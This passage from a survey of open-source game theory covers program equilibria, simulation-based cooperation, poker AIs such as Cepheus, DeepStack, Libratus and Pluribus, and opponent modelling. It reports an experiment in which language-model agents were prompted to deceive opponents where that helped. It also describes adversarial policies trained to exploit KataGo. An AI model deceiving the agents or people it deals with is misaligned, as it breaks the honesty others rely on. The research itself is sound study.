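Among these five, PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent. But it isn't the best program in general, because an opponent could defect against any program that exploits unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues looked for a useful sense in which one such program could be optimal and found several obstacles.

A search through all possible proofs never ends if there is no proof to find. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two programs of this kind still cooperate if they consider only proofs up to some length *k*, provided *k* is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies this program, called *DupocBot* ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), and *CupodBot*, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Two CupodBots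 defect against each other because each finds a proof that the other will.

Critch and his co-authors had left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, and Duclaux and colleagues found a short answer. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect, while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing.

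They checked their results with Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. But they didn't run the programs, because searching through every proof up to length *k* is impractical, though it would eventually end. Some match-ups remain undecided. Their outcomes depend on whether a program can prove, within length *k*, that another program's search of the same length will fail.

### Cooperating after a simulation

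Running the opponent's code is easier than proving things about it, but two programs that simulate each other can run forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, described a simple program that avoids this. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's action.

If ε is 0.05 and two such programs play each other, each simulation has a 5% chance of ending the chain. The chain almost certainly stops, after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

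A program that always defects can take advantage of the 5%. It earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, and Oesterheld's program earns 0.95. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability *q* faces cooperation with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, because the simulation has the same probabilities as the opponent's real choice. With the usual payoffs, the opponent earns

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

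When ε is at most 1/3, this is largest at *q* = 1, where it equals 3, so two copies of the program are in equilibrium. Unlike the exact-copy program, this one responds the same way to any two opponents that behave alike.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If ε is 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the simulations can multiply without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have taken place. Each program simulates the earlier rounds by passing on a shortened version of the sequence. The number of rounds left to simulate falls at every level, so the process stops.

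### Many equilibria

Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since a player who replaced one of them would still face defection. Tennenholtz proved a more general result, a *folk theorem* similar to those for repeated games. Any set of payoffs that the players could get by randomizing independently is the outcome of some program equilibrium, provided each player gets at least their minmax payoff, the lowest the others can hold them to. In this equilibrium, all the players submit the same program, which specifies each player's part and how to punish anyone whose program differs.

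In the prisoner's dilemma, the minmax payoff is 1. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, they earn 1.5 and 4 on average. This unequal outcome is also an equilibrium outcome, because the player who earns 1.5 would earn at most 1 by submitting any other program. In matching pennies, each player's minmax payoff is 0.5 and the payoffs always add to 1, so every program equilibrium gives each player 0.5.

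Simulation can reproduce much of this range. Cooper and colleagues prove that with shared random numbers, their programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minmax payoff. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based design can support all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

Transparency therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. They still need some way to arrive at one, such as an agreement or trial and error. Duclaux and colleagues tested trial and error with eight programs, including DupocBot and several that use simulation. Some of the equilibria had full cooperation, some partial and some none. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. From random starting mixtures, every population reached full cooperation.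 The result depends somewhat on which programs are included and on how the undecided match-ups turn out. With ten programs, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation, and with the opposite assumption about the undecided match-ups, 95.9% did.

### Players whose choices are always foreseen

Another group of models does select a single outcome by assuming a stronger kind of knowledge. In a program game, a player who considers submitting a different program takes the opponent's program as fixed. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that each program can read the other's actual code, but nothing guarantees that the two programs would still have been identical if one player had chosen a different program. In the *perfectly transparent equilibrium*, players would have foreseen one another's choices whatever they had been.

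*Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (Fourny, 2018) describes how to find this equilibrium by elimination. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so neither would accept an outcome that gives them 0. This rules out both outcomes where only one player cooperates. In the outcomes that remain, cooperating leads to 3 and defecting leads to 1, so each player can now guarantee 3 by cooperating. This rules out mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation.

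The method applies to games in which no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. It leaves at most one outcome, and in some games it leaves none. When an outcome remains, no other outcome is better for every player.

Fourny's players cooperate because each reasons that if they defected, the opponent would have foreseen it and defected too. Aumann and Brandenburger's players instead hold the opponent's choice fixed when they compare their own actions. Under that assumption, rational players who know one another's choices must be in a Nash equilibrium, which here means mutual defection.

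One of Howard's examples shows how such a link could exist. A program on a fast computer simulates a slower opponent and copies the move it predicts. A programmer who knows this should make the slower program cooperate, for a payoff of 3 instead of 1. But only the fast program predicts the other's move, and the link exists because its code copies that move. Without a mechanism like this, independently designed agents have little reason to expect such a link. Fourny calls the assumption of complete foresight "outrageously unrealistic", though he adds that it is enough for the players to *believe* that they are all perfect predictors.

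### Language models that read and write the programs

Analysing an unfamiliar opponent's code was difficult before language models. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read one another's code, the top three ignored it and played randomly.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could do better. They collected 239 Python programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate for all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To prevent the models from relying on names such as "TitForTat", they removed comments and masked the class names in one version, and scrambled all the names in another. The table gives accuracy for some of the models. The last column is for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning,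 which o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 do anyway.

| Model | Original code | Class names masked | All names scrambled | All names scrambled, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 75.9% | 77.2% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 59.8% | 59.3% | 51.9% | 78.8% |
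| Mistral Small (24B) | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% | 73.9% |

The better models could evidently follow the code's logic without helpful names. They did worse on programs that randomise. But the question covers only a small part of each policy. The correct answer is the same for grim trigger, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, although a player needs to tell them apart to respond well.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent saw the program its opponent had used in the previous stage, then wrote its own program to play a ten-round game. The prompts told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the *coin game*, in which players move around a grid collecting coins,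 and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour.

All three types generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent. Deceptive and payoff-maximising agents took only moderate advantage of cooperative ones. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. The agents still adapted to each other, but mostly by rewriting their programs between stages. In the prisoner's dilemma the programs became simpler, often variants of tit-for-tat.

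Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the payoffs to calculate which type of agent would spread in a large population. In the coin game, payoff-maximising agents displaced the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. As the folk theorem would lead one to expect, readable code didn't ensure that cooperative agents would win.

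In Glass's game, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally with the other or takes it all. A language model reads both documents and determines what the dictator's strategy implies. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner was "share if and only if the recipient would share with this strategy". Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last.

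When two copies of the winning strategy meet, its text is consistent with both players sharing or both taking. A proof settles the equivalent question for FairBot, whereas in Glass's tournament the model judged that they should share. Such a model can handle paraphrases but can also misread a document. With Glass's payoffs, a player loses about five times as much when it misses out on a share because of a misreading as when it gives a share away. A player therefore needs to be easy to understand as well as willing to cooperate.

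The tournament also shows why no strategy is best against everyone. One entrant took from unconditional sharers, and another took from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. With Glass's payoffs, taking from unconditional sharers is worthwhile only if there are more than about five of them for every entrant like the second.

### Short programs and neural networks

In these experiments, the policy that an opponent can read is a short program or document written by a language model. The model is itself a much larger policy, which the opponent can't read. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's ten-stage games, an agent could inspect the opponent's last program but not how the opponent would write its next one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner caution that agents may know less in practice than they would with full access to the code, and that the models may have learned from published work on these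 games.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls the difficulty with neural networks a "representational bottleneck". A network's policy consists of millions of numbers with no obvious meaning, and different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. Feeding one network's numbers into another takes a lot of computation and is unlikely to be informative. Lin and colleagues therefore have language models write the policies as code, then repeatedly revise each program in response to the other. This method worked in several simple coordination games and in a cooperative task where agents collect food on a grid. It avoids the bottleneck only where a readable program can play the game well enough to replace the network.

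A player can simulate a network without understanding it. Cooper and colleagues note that Oesterheld's program can be used against opponents that are hard to interpret, whereas proving anything about a large network may be impossible. But the player needs a copy of the network that it can run, and the copy must not be able to distinguish the simulation from the real game. Otherwise, the network would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

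Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that takes any action they like and looks the same to the opponent. This can happen, for example, if the opponent has only tested the program on certain inputs, because it can behave differently on all the others. Under this assumption, and as long as players don't randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

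Partial information can be enough if it makes such changes visible. In another experiment, Duclaux and colleagues gave their eight programs an imperfect signal of which program they were facing. They measured the signal by the share of the uncertainty it removed, from 0 to 1. When the signal reflected how the programs behave, programs that cooperated if they assigned at least a 50% probability to facing a suitable opponent could sustain full cooperation with a signal of 0.14. Programs that required 80% needed 0.48, and those that required certainty needed 1.

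## From 2007: game-playing programs that ignore the opponent and programs that model it

A poker player can't inspect an opponent's policy or see the opponent's cards. The best-known poker programs largely ignore who they are playing and aim for something close to von Neumann's safe play against everyone. Other programs estimate the opponent's policy and try to profit from its weaknesses, which is risky if the estimate is wrong.

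### Regret at every decision point

A poker player makes many decisions, each with different information. An *information set* is a group of situations that the player can't tell apart, such as all the hands the opponent might hold when the player has two aces and the opponent has just raised. A policy gives a probability for each action at each information set. We could apply an ordinary regret-minimising rule by treating every complete policy as a single action, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the size of the game.

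Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, found a way to divide the work. Their method, *counterfactual regret minimisation*, keeps a separate regret for each action at each information set. Write *w*_t(*I*) for the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play to information set *I* in round *t* if the player did everything possible to get there. Write *u*_t(*I*) for the player's expected payoff from that point under their current policy, and *u*_t(*I*, *a*) for the same payoff if they always took action *a* at *I*. The counterfactual regret is

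*R*(*I*, *a*) = Σ_t *w*_t(*I*) · [*u*_t(*I*, *a*) − *u*_t(*I*)].

At each information set, the player uses the rule based on Blackwell's approachability, choosing each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the player's total regret is at most the sum of the largest positive regret at each information set. The player can therefore learn each decision separately, and its regret per round still falls towards zero.

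The simplified poker hand from the discussion of Aumann and Maschler shows how this works. Each player puts 1 into the pot, and the first draws a high or low card and either folds or bets 1 more. After a bet, the second folds or calls, and a call wins only against a low card. Suppose both players start by choosing each action half the time. With a low card, betting is worth −0.5 to the first player, folding is worth −1, and the even mix is worth −0.75. Betting is 0.25 better than the mix and a low card comes up half the time, so betting gets a regret of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Folding is 0.25 worse, so it gets −0.125. In round 2, the first player therefore always bets with a low card. By the same method, the second player always calls.

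Against a player who always calls, betting with a low card loses 2 and folding loses 1. The regret for folding rises by 0.5 to 0.375, while the regret for betting stays at 0.125. In round 3, the first player bluffs with probability 0.125/0.5 = 1/4. The probabilities keep changing, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which the first player bets with a low card a third of the time and the second calls two-thirds of the time.

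In two-player zero-sum games, two copies of such a learner can approximate minimax play by playing each other, because their average policies approach an equilibrium. During this *self-play*, each copy calculates its regrets from the other's current policy. Training therefore uses full knowledge of the opponent's policy, but the finished program needs no information about the people it will play against.

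Zinkevich and colleagues applied the method to two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which all bets have fixed sizes. The game has about 9 × 10^17 states, so they grouped similar hands into ten "buckets" in each betting round, which left about 1.6 × 10^12 states. Two billion rounds of self-play took less than 14 days on four processors. In the simplified game, no opponent could win more than 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand on average against the resulting policy. A policy's *exploitability* is this worst-case loss, measured relative to the value of the game. Zinkevich and colleagues warned that an opponent in the real game might do much better, because it can distinguish hands that the program treats as the same.

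### Poker matches against people

In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), Bowling, Burch and colleagues describe Cepheus, a program that needed no such simplification. They had announced the result in 2015. Cepheus uses a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation that resets negative regrets to zero, so it can return to an action that did badly early on as soon as that action becomes useful. The calculation took 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each.

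Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a *big blind*, a forced bet that one player makes before seeing any cards. A professional hopes to win at least 50 of these units per hand from a weaker player, and someone who folds every hand loses 750 per hand. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986, which means it loses an average of 0.986 units per hand to an opponent who knows the best way to beat it. Such an opponent could play 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years (about 61 million hands) and still have about a 1-in-20 chance of being behind, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved.

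Two-player *no-limit* hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has more than 10^160 decision points, too many for any program to store a policy covering them all. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) solves this by computing a new policy for the rest of the hand at each decision. It looks a few moves ahead and then uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand is worth.

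DeepStack tracks the probability of each hand it could be holding, given how it has played, because an opponent who knew its policy could work out these probabilities. For each hand the opponent might hold, it stores only a limit on how much that hand may earn, and it looks for play that respects all these limits. It never estimates which hands the opponent is likely to have. When the opponent bets, DeepStack updates the pot and the bets on the table but not the probabilities or the limits. Its policy also doesn't adapt to the opponent during a match.

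In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professional players from 17 countries and won an average of 492 units per hand. This margin may overstate its advantage over the best professionals, since only 11 players completed the requested 3,000 hands and only the top three received prizes. Against those 11 players, DeepStack won an estimated 394 units per hand, and its lead was statistically significant against all but one.

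Libratus faced stronger opposition in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it defeated four top specialists over 120,000 hands. Carnegie Mellon University gives its margin as 147 units per hand. Libratus began with a precomputed policy for a simplified game and worked out more detailed policies during play. Unlike Cepheus and DeepStack, it made some use of its opponents' behaviour. Brown and Sandholm (2017) write in *Libratus* that a "self-improving module" added to the precomputed policy "based on opponent behavior". The program used the humans' bets to decide which missing parts of the policy were most worth computing, but filled them with approximate equilibrium play instead of trying to exploit the humans' habits.

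In 2019, Pluribus extended this success to six-player games. Carnegie Mellon University describes two experiments. In one, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that Pluribus won an average of 48 units per hand in the first experiment and 32 in the second. The first margin was about $480 per 100 hands, according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*.

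| Program | Game | Human opponents | Hands | Average win (thousandths of a big blind per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | Two-player limit | Visitors to a website | 3,564,094 | 169.9 |
| DeepStack | Two-player no-limit | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 492 |
| Libratus | Two-player no-limit | 4 top specialists | 120,000 | 147 |
| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 |
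| Pluribus (five copies) | Six-player no-limit | 2 professionals, one at a time | 10,000 | 32 |

The margins are not comparable, because the games and opponents differ. Cepheus, for instance, won 225 units per hand from the weakest fifth of its regular visitors and 87 from the strongest fifth.

### Why six players remove the guarantee

There is a theoretical reason to expect the two-player programs to succeed, which is that no opponent can win much on average from a program that plays close to equilibrium. This argument fails with six players because, even if a program plays an exact equilibrium, two or more opponents could change their play together and leave it worse off, as in the three-player coin game discussed earlier.

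Facebook AI, which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, gives another reason, using a game in which players choose positions on a ring and try to stay far from one another. On a clock face with three players, one equilibrium is 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Others are 1, 5 and 9, and 2, 6 and 10. If each player computes a different one of these, they might choose 12, 5 and 10, which is not an equilibrium because two of them are only two hours apart. In two-player zero-sum games, strategies taken from different equilibria always form an equilibrium.

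Facebook AI says that the algorithms behind Pluribus are not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium in games with more than two players. The developers instead set out to build a program that "empirically defeats human opponents", and Pluribus did. Its creator Noam Brown told Discover that it wins even when professionals have time to observe its strategy and adapt. But this evidence comes from opponents who each play for themselves, so it puts no upper limit on how much a coordinated group could win against Pluribus.

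### Beating strong players and resisting the worst opponent

A program can beat strong opponents and still be easy for a specialised opponent to exploit. Bowling and colleagues measured both properties for a series of limit hold'em programs. The table gives each program's average loss per hand, in thousandths of a big blind.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
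| Hyperborean 2007 | 27.4 | 298 |
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37 |

Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008, although an opponent designed to exploit it could have won 235 units per hand. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its predecessors did, but it was much more exploitable than they were. Cepheus isn't designed to exploit weaknesses, so it wins little from a program whose mistakes only a specialised opponent would exploit.

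The gap was larger in no-limit hold'em. Moravčík and colleagues tested earlier programs with a method that reads a program's action probabilities and looks for profitable responses. Three strong programs each lost more than 3,000 units per hand, over four times what they would have lost by always folding. The same method lost to DeepStack. This result is encouraging but doesn't prove that DeepStack is safe from exploitation, because the method finds only some weaknesses. DeepStack's theoretical guarantee also doesn't cover the version that played people, which considered only a few bet sizes to decide quickly.

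In Go, both players see the whole board, so a perfect policy wouldn't need to randomise or hide anything. Superhuman Go programs have still proved highly exploitable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, one of the strongest programs, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Human experts learned to use the same method without a computer's help.

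*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested three defences: training on positions from known attacks, repeatedly training against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the original attack. Playing an enormous number of games against itself had taught KataGo to beat opponents like itself, but not one trained to exploit its weaknesses.

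Exploitability measures how much a player loses to the worst-case opponent, which knows the player's policy. Researchers can measure it exactly only when a game is small enough to find that opponent. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) made this practical for five fairly large games: liar's dice, two versions of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, and two of the board game Hex with hidden moves. The largest has about 29 billion states, but the researchers' software computes a policy's exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds. In MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026), Samuel Sokota, one of the researchers, says that the worst-case opponent in poker can't see the player's hand but "would know how I would behave for any given hand".

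Rudolph and colleagues compared seven training methods in about 7,000 runs. Four came from game theory, including one based on counterfactual regret minimisation. The other three were general-purpose *policy gradient* methods, which repeatedly adjust a neural network in the direction that raises its expected payoff. The policy gradient methods generally had the lowest exploitability, and none of the game-theoretic methods outperformed them. Many researchers had assumed that policy gradient methods were unsuitable for games with hidden information, because two learners that keep responding to each other can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

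One of the three, *magnetic mirror descent*, shows why this is less surprising than it seems. If *q*(*a*) is the current value of action *a*, its new policy π maximises

E_π[*q*(*a*)] − α · *D*(π, ρ) − (1/η) · *D*(π, π_t),

where π_t is the current policy, ρ is usually an even mix, and *D* measures how different two policies are. The last term limits the size of each step. If α is zero, the formula reduces to the multiplicative weights rule. A positive α also pulls the policy towards an even mix, which can stop the circling. Other policy gradient methods contain similar terms, but researchers had often tuned them for single-agent problems, which require less randomness.

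The comparison is limited because four of its five games are closely related and it included only one version of most of the game-theoretic approaches, which have dozens of variants. Each run also stopped after 10 million steps, although early tests suggested that every method would still be improving at that point.

### The price of exploiting an opponent

Safe play earns exactly 0.5 a round in matching pennies, even against a player who shows heads 70% of the time. Suppose the matcher shows heads outright with probability *w* and otherwise mixes evenly. Against the 70% player, this earns

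0.7*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 + 0.2*w*.

But if the opponent always shows tails, it earns only 0.5 − 0.5*w*. A *w* of 0.2 raises the expected payoff to 0.54 and lowers the guarantee to 0.4. For any *w*, the guarantee falls by 2.5 times as much as the expected payoff rises, so deviating makes sense only if the player trusts their model.

In 2007, Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a way to express how much a player trusts its model of the opponent. Their *restricted Nash response* is a best policy against an opponent who follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most. In matching pennies, always showing heads instead of mixing evenly gains the player 0.2 on average if the opponent follows the model and loses 0.5 otherwise. Always showing heads is therefore better if 0.2*p* is greater than 0.5(1 − *p*), which is true when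 *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Below that, the player should mix evenly.

Games with more actions allow better compromises. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1.

| Player's policy | Payoff if the model is right | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0 | 0 |
| Paper outright a third of the time, otherwise an even mix | 0.083 | −0.333 |
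| Paper two-thirds of the time, rock otherwise | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The third policy earns twice as much as the second for the same risk, because it never throws scissors, which does worst against this opponent. This policy is the restricted Nash response whenever *p* is between 2/3 and 8/9. Always throwing paper earns only 50% more than the third policy, with three times the risk.

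*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) mentions a related idea, the *ε-safe best response*, which limits exploitability directly and earns as much as possible against the model within that limit. In this example, a limit of 1/3 gives the same mix of paper and rock. Both ideas are designed for two-player zero-sum games, where a rational opponent would also aim for the player's worst case.

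With either approach, the player is guaranteed less than the value of the game. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2012), Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a player can exploit an opponent and still guarantee itself the value of the game over the whole match, if it risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

Suppose the column player in the top-and-bottom game from von Neumann's theory has the extra column that always loses them 2. The value of the game is 1/7. If the column player chooses the extra column in round 1, the row player's safe mix earns 2, which is 13/7 more than the value. The row player can then safely play top outright in round 2. At worst this loses 1, which is 8/7 below the value and leaves a surplus of 5/7. If the column player picks left instead, the row player earns 3 and has a larger surplus to risk in round 3.

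Lucky wins don't add to this surplus; only the opponent's mistakes do. A matching pennies player who mixes evenly might win ten rounds in a row, but the opponent has made no mistake, since an even mix earns 0.5 on average against every choice. The surplus therefore stays at zero, and the player can never exploit a 70% heads player without some risk of falling below the game's value. Poker offers more opportunities because many bad plays lose money even against equilibrium play. But players who don't see the opponent's cards can't always tell whether a fold was a mistake, so they have to estimate the surplus cautiously.

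### Models that settle on the wrong policy

Both approaches need a model of the opponent. If the players can see everything that happens, a player can build one by counting how often a fixed opponent takes each action in each situation. But in poker, a player doesn't see the cards an opponent folds, so the player has to infer how likely each possible situation was.

A Bayesian player could in principle assign probabilities to all of the opponent's possible policies. In practice, programs draw a small sample of policies before play begins, update only the probabilities of those policies during play, and respond to the resulting mixture. Ganzfried shows that this mixture may never approach the opponent's true policy, even if that policy never changes.

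His clearest example uses three sampled policies for rock-paper-scissors, and an opponent who chooses each throw a third of the time.

| Sampled policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

An equal mixture of the three policies matches the opponent exactly, but the program settles on one of them because Bayes' rule assumes that a single policy produced the whole record. If the policies start out equally probable and the opponent has made each throw *n* times, the probability of each policy is proportional to the product of the probabilities it assigns to the three throws, raised to the power *n*. The first policy reaches about 65% after 30 rounds and 99.8% after 300, so the program converges on the false conclusion that the opponent prefers paper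 and scissors to rock.

In this case the error doesn't reduce the player's earnings, because every response to an even mix earns 0. A player with a badly wrong model can therefore still choose a best response. Ganzfried's experiments suggest that errors usually reduce earnings slightly. He used Kuhn poker, which has three cards and at most one bet, and generated 100 opponents at random. With ten sampled policies each, three existing methods were earning between 0.537 and 0.557 per hand after 3,000 hands. A player who knew the opponent's policy would have earned 0.576. The best equilibrium strategy for each opponent earned only 0.173, so using an imperfect model earned far more than playing safely against these opponents.

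Ganzfried's own method searches all possible policies, not just a sample, for the most probable one. It describes a policy by the probability of each sequence of actions, which makes the search an optimisation problem where any local optimum is also the best overall. In the same test, it earned 0.573. He proves that its estimate approaches the true policy if the player keeps making choices that reveal enough about the opponent. A best response to the current model may not reveal enough. For example, a player who believes that the opponent folds to every bet will keep betting, and may never find out how the opponent responds to a check.

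### Policies that the player never needs to tell apart

A player doesn't need to recover the opponent's exact policy to find a best response. In *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) call two opponent policies *observationally equivalent* if they produce the same probabilities for everything the player could observe, however the player acts. Because the player observes their own payoff, any given policy they choose earns the same on average against both opponent policies, so both have the same best responses.

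A player making a final offer in a negotiation may face an opponent who is equally likely to care most about books, hats or balls. One such opponent rejects the offer only if they prefer books, and another only if they prefer hats. If the player never learns the opponent's preferences, both appear to reject the offer a third of the time, so the player can't tell them apart and has no reason to care which one they face.

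Policies that have behaved the same so far are not observationally equivalent if a different choice by the player would tell them apart. For example, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation both cooperate as long as the player does, but only grim trigger punishes a defection.

Nguyen and colleagues propose two estimators. The first starts with a library of plausible policies and assumes that the opponent picks one at random for each play of the game. It estimates how often the opponent uses each policy, which avoids the mistake in the rock-paper-scissors example. The second uses no library and works like Ganzfried's method, except that it represents only the decisions that the opponent could have faced, given what the player saw. With enough exploration, the loss from responding to the second estimator's model instead of the true policy shrinks to zero. The same is true of the first if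 some mixture of the library's policies is equivalent to the opponent's policy.

They tested both methods in Leduc poker, a six-card game with 468 information sets per player, and in two versions of *Deal or No Deal*, a negotiation over how to divide a set of items. They scored each model by how much the best response to it lost compared with the best response to the actual opponent. A score of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the same loss as assuming the opponent chooses every action with equal probability.

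When the library could represent the opponent, the first method scored below 0.01 after one observed play per information set of the opponent, which is 468 hands in Leduc. The methods without a library did worse even with 100 times as much data. When the library couldn't represent the opponent, the first method did no better than assuming random play. In that case, the second method scored 0.058 in Leduc, but only after 46,800 hands, which would take a person 234 hours at 200 hands an hour. It was about as accurate as Ganzfried's method in the games where Nguyen and colleagues could run both, and on average 32 to 269 times faster, depending on which player moved first.

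Learning during play was harder. Over 4,680 hands of Leduc against opponents outside the library, the second method had an average loss of 0.49, while the library methods did worse than assuming random play. Nguyen and colleagues then made the second method choose at random 10% of the time, which satisfies the theory's requirement for exploration. This raised its average loss to 1.4, so within that number of hands the extra information didn't make up for the losses from exploring.

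These opponents never changed their policies, so they were easier to learn about than people who adapt. Those outside the library also had action probabilities set at random, so they may not resemble real players. With several unknown opponents, the probability of each observation depends on the product of their policies, and the search for the most probable explanation may get stuck on a wrong one.

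## From 2015: idealised agents that reason about opponents as complex as themselves

A poker program that models its opponent usually assumes that the opponent isn't modelling it in return. If both players build models, each model has to contain the other, and two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish. Bayesian players have a similar problem, because each player's prior must give some probability to an opponent who reasons in the same way. Since 2015, researchers have studied idealised agents that can reason about opponents as complex as themselves by consulting a shared imaginary device that answers questions about how they will behave.

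### A device that may answer at random

In computability theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer in general. The best known is the halting oracle, which determines whether a given program will ever stop. A player with a halting oracle could predict any ordinary program, but not another player with the same oracle.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an oracle that can answer questions about the programs that consult it. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number *p*. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, at random.

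The last rule covers programs that do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. If the oracle answers yes with probability *s*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *s*. Unless this is exactly 1/2, the rules require a definite answer, which would again be wrong. The oracle must therefore answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, so the rules allow both answers.

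An oracle that handles this one program might fail on others, but Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys the rules for every question at once. Like Nash's proof that equilibria exist, their proof uses a fixed-point theorem. It doesn't show how to find the oracle.

### Players who consult the same oracle

A player can use this oracle to choose a best response without simulating anyone. Suppose the player has two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. Let *d* be the expected payoff of the first action minus that of the second. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + *d*)/2. This probability is above one half exactly when the first action is better. The player then asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and takes the first action if the answer is yes.

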